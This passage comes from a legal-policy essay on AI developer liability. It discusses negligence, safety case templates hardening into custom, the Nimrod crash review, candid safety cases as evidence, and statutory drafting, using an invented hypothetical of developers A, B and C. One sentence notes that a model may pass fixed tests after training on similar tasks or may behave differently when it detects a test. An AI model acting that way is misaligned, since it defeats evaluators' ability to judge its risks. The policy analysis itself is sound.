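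Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care in negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries, such as losses from fraud by a malfunctioning AI sales agent. He would also let a claimant reach the jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without other evidence that the developer was careless. All three patients in the hypothetical case might then get a trial, and the guidance would matter mainly in the developers' defense. C would have to defend itself despite its better method, but patients would no longer need to pay for an expensive investigation to reach a jury.

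He does not think these changes would be enough, and wants a regulator or neutral experts to check, before any accident, that developers are investigating their risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) similarly favors legal duties for chatbot companies over voluntary commitments. Negligence seems the best of these approaches when guidance may be wrong, because a court can credit A for following the guidance without treating it as final. But negligence depends partly on what a developer knew, which gives developers a reason not to investigate their risks.

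### Whether safety case templates become the rule

A goal-based safety case should be less likely than a list of tests to become a fixed standard, because the developer can change its method without waiting for the regulator. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues is also limited to about a year of expected improvement in the model.

But rewriting a safety case can mean putting new numbers into an old argument. In the invented case, the annex offered the standard tests as one acceptable method. A developer's lawyer would prefer an argument that the agency had already accepted, and a reviewer could check it faster than a new one. After several approvals, a developer with a different argument would have to justify both its model and its method. Similarly, under the payment card standard, a company that customizes its password controls must do much more work than one that keeps the 90-day rule.

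A safety case can become a mere paper exercise even without a rigid template. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those responsible had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a way to document this. The failure shows that requiring an argument for safety does not guarantee a real investigation, though a single example cannot show how often safety cases go wrong.

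Some AI safety case templates would fail visibly. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a disaster fails when tests show that the model is strong enough, whereas a password rule can last for years without anyone noticing that it does little good. A template based on a fixed set of tests is more dangerous, because a model may pass after its developer has trained it on similar tasks, or may behave differently when it detects a test.

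In practice, it matters whether reviewers reject weak safety cases that follow the template and accept strong ones that do not. A regulator could make both more likely by publishing several worked examples with different arguments and explaining its rejections. It could also ask each developer to state what evidence would prove its argument wrong. Without these practices, the legal goal would stay flexible, but the approved argument would become custom, which a claimant or developer could then cite in court.

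### Candid safety cases as evidence

A good safety case describes the risks that remain. Suppose developer A's safety case had admitted that the standard tests missed one in five dangerous changes to drug records, but argued that nurses would catch most of them. The patient could use this passage to prove that A had foreseen the injury. American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, and the patient's lawyer would not have to hire an expert to discover the error rate.

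The same passage could help A by showing that it had measured the risk and had a reason to accept it, as Hand's formula requires. A jury might respect that reasoning, or might be angry that A knew about the danger and released the agent anyway. A developer that wrote a vaguer document would avoid this risk with the jury, at least until the patient's lawyers obtained emails showing that it knew about the danger.

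Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. This especially worries him because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. The British noise litigation gives his concern some support, since Pretty Polly's own memorandum on hearing damage helped make the company liable.

But ignorance is not a reliable defense, because under a test like the one in *Stokes*, a frontier developer with large research teams could hardly claim to have only average knowledge of its own model. A misleading document carries risks too. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it would not usually apply to an error in one patient's record.

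Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant generally cannot use improvements a developer made to its methods after an accident to prove that the developer had been negligent. The improvements may be admissible for another purpose, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The rule would not exclude a safety case written before the accident, so it gives no similar protection to a developer that identified the danger in advance.

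This is a serious problem for the information-only stage that Buhl and colleagues propose as practice. Developers would probably send drafts to their lawyers, who would remove the estimates and admissions the regulator most needed. If the law also required specific investigations, as Ramakrishnan recommends, a developer could no longer remain ignorant by choosing not to look, but it would still have a reason to describe the results cautiously.

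### Drafting an interim rule that does not freeze

The simplest precaution is for the agency to write that its guidance is not a standard of care. This disclaimer may help a judge who reads the whole text, but it does little about an institution that has copied one number from it. CDC called its 2016 opioid guideline voluntary, and states and insurers still turned its figures into limits.

An expiry date works better, but its effect depends on what expires. If the invented guidance had simply lapsed at the end of 2029, developers would have had no current official advice in 2030. They would probably have kept using the standard tests, which a court could then treat as custom. If a statute had made the guidance a complete shield, putting the expiry date on the shield would be safer. The advice would remain available, but a developer that relied on it in 2030 would have to defend it as reasonable.

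Citing a dated edition makes clear which text applies. The court in 2031 would need to know this to judge a release in 2028, so agencies should keep every edition public and mark the dates when each was current. But a statute that names the 2027 edition has the same weakness as Maine's copied medical guidelines, because it doesn't change until the state amends it.

An updating clause like Ohio's avoids that problem, but it would not have helped in early 2030, because the overdue 2027 text was still the agency's current version. A legislature could combine the two approaches and provide, for example, that:

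- compliance counts only if the developer followed the edition in force when it released the model
- a developer has six months to adopt a new edition, or less if the agency declares the old one dangerous
- the protection ends three years after an edition's publication unless the agency has reviewed the text and published its reasons for keeping it
- the protection does not cover a developer that knew the text's method was inadequate and had a practical alternative

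The third condition would have ended A's protection in 2030 without requiring the agency to finish its revision on time. An agency could still renew a text without much thought, so the published reasons matter. The fourth condition would deny protection to a developer with a memo like A's, but it would also restore some of the incentive not to investigate. A legislature could reduce that effect by requiring every developer to look for weaknesses in the method, so that a developer that didn't look would not qualify either.

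The last remedy is to limit how parties can use the guidance in court. A one-way rule like Maine's would protect A but prevent B's patient from using the clearest official evidence of what B should have done. A law that kept the guidance out of trials altogether would treat both sides equally, but the jury would have to rely on paid experts, as in the Pennsylvania scaffold case.

Protecting the candid safety case would be more useful than protecting the guidance. American law already gives similar protection to reports on dangerous roads that states compile to qualify for certain federal safety funds. Claimants cannot obtain those reports for a damages suit or use them as evidence. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld that protection but read it narrowly, excluding information that another agency had collected for its own purposes, such as police accident reports.

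A similar law for AI could keep an information-only safety case out of negligence trials but leave the underlying test results, emails and engineers' testimony available. A's patient could not read the jury the passage about missed errors, but could obtain the test data behind it. The patient's case would be more expensive as a result. Developers would also try to describe ordinary business records as part of the safety case, so the protection should cover only documents they actually submit to the regulator. It should end when the regulator begins using safety cases to approve or block releases, because developers would then be writing them to satisfy a legal requirement, not as a practice exercise, and would have less claim to protection.
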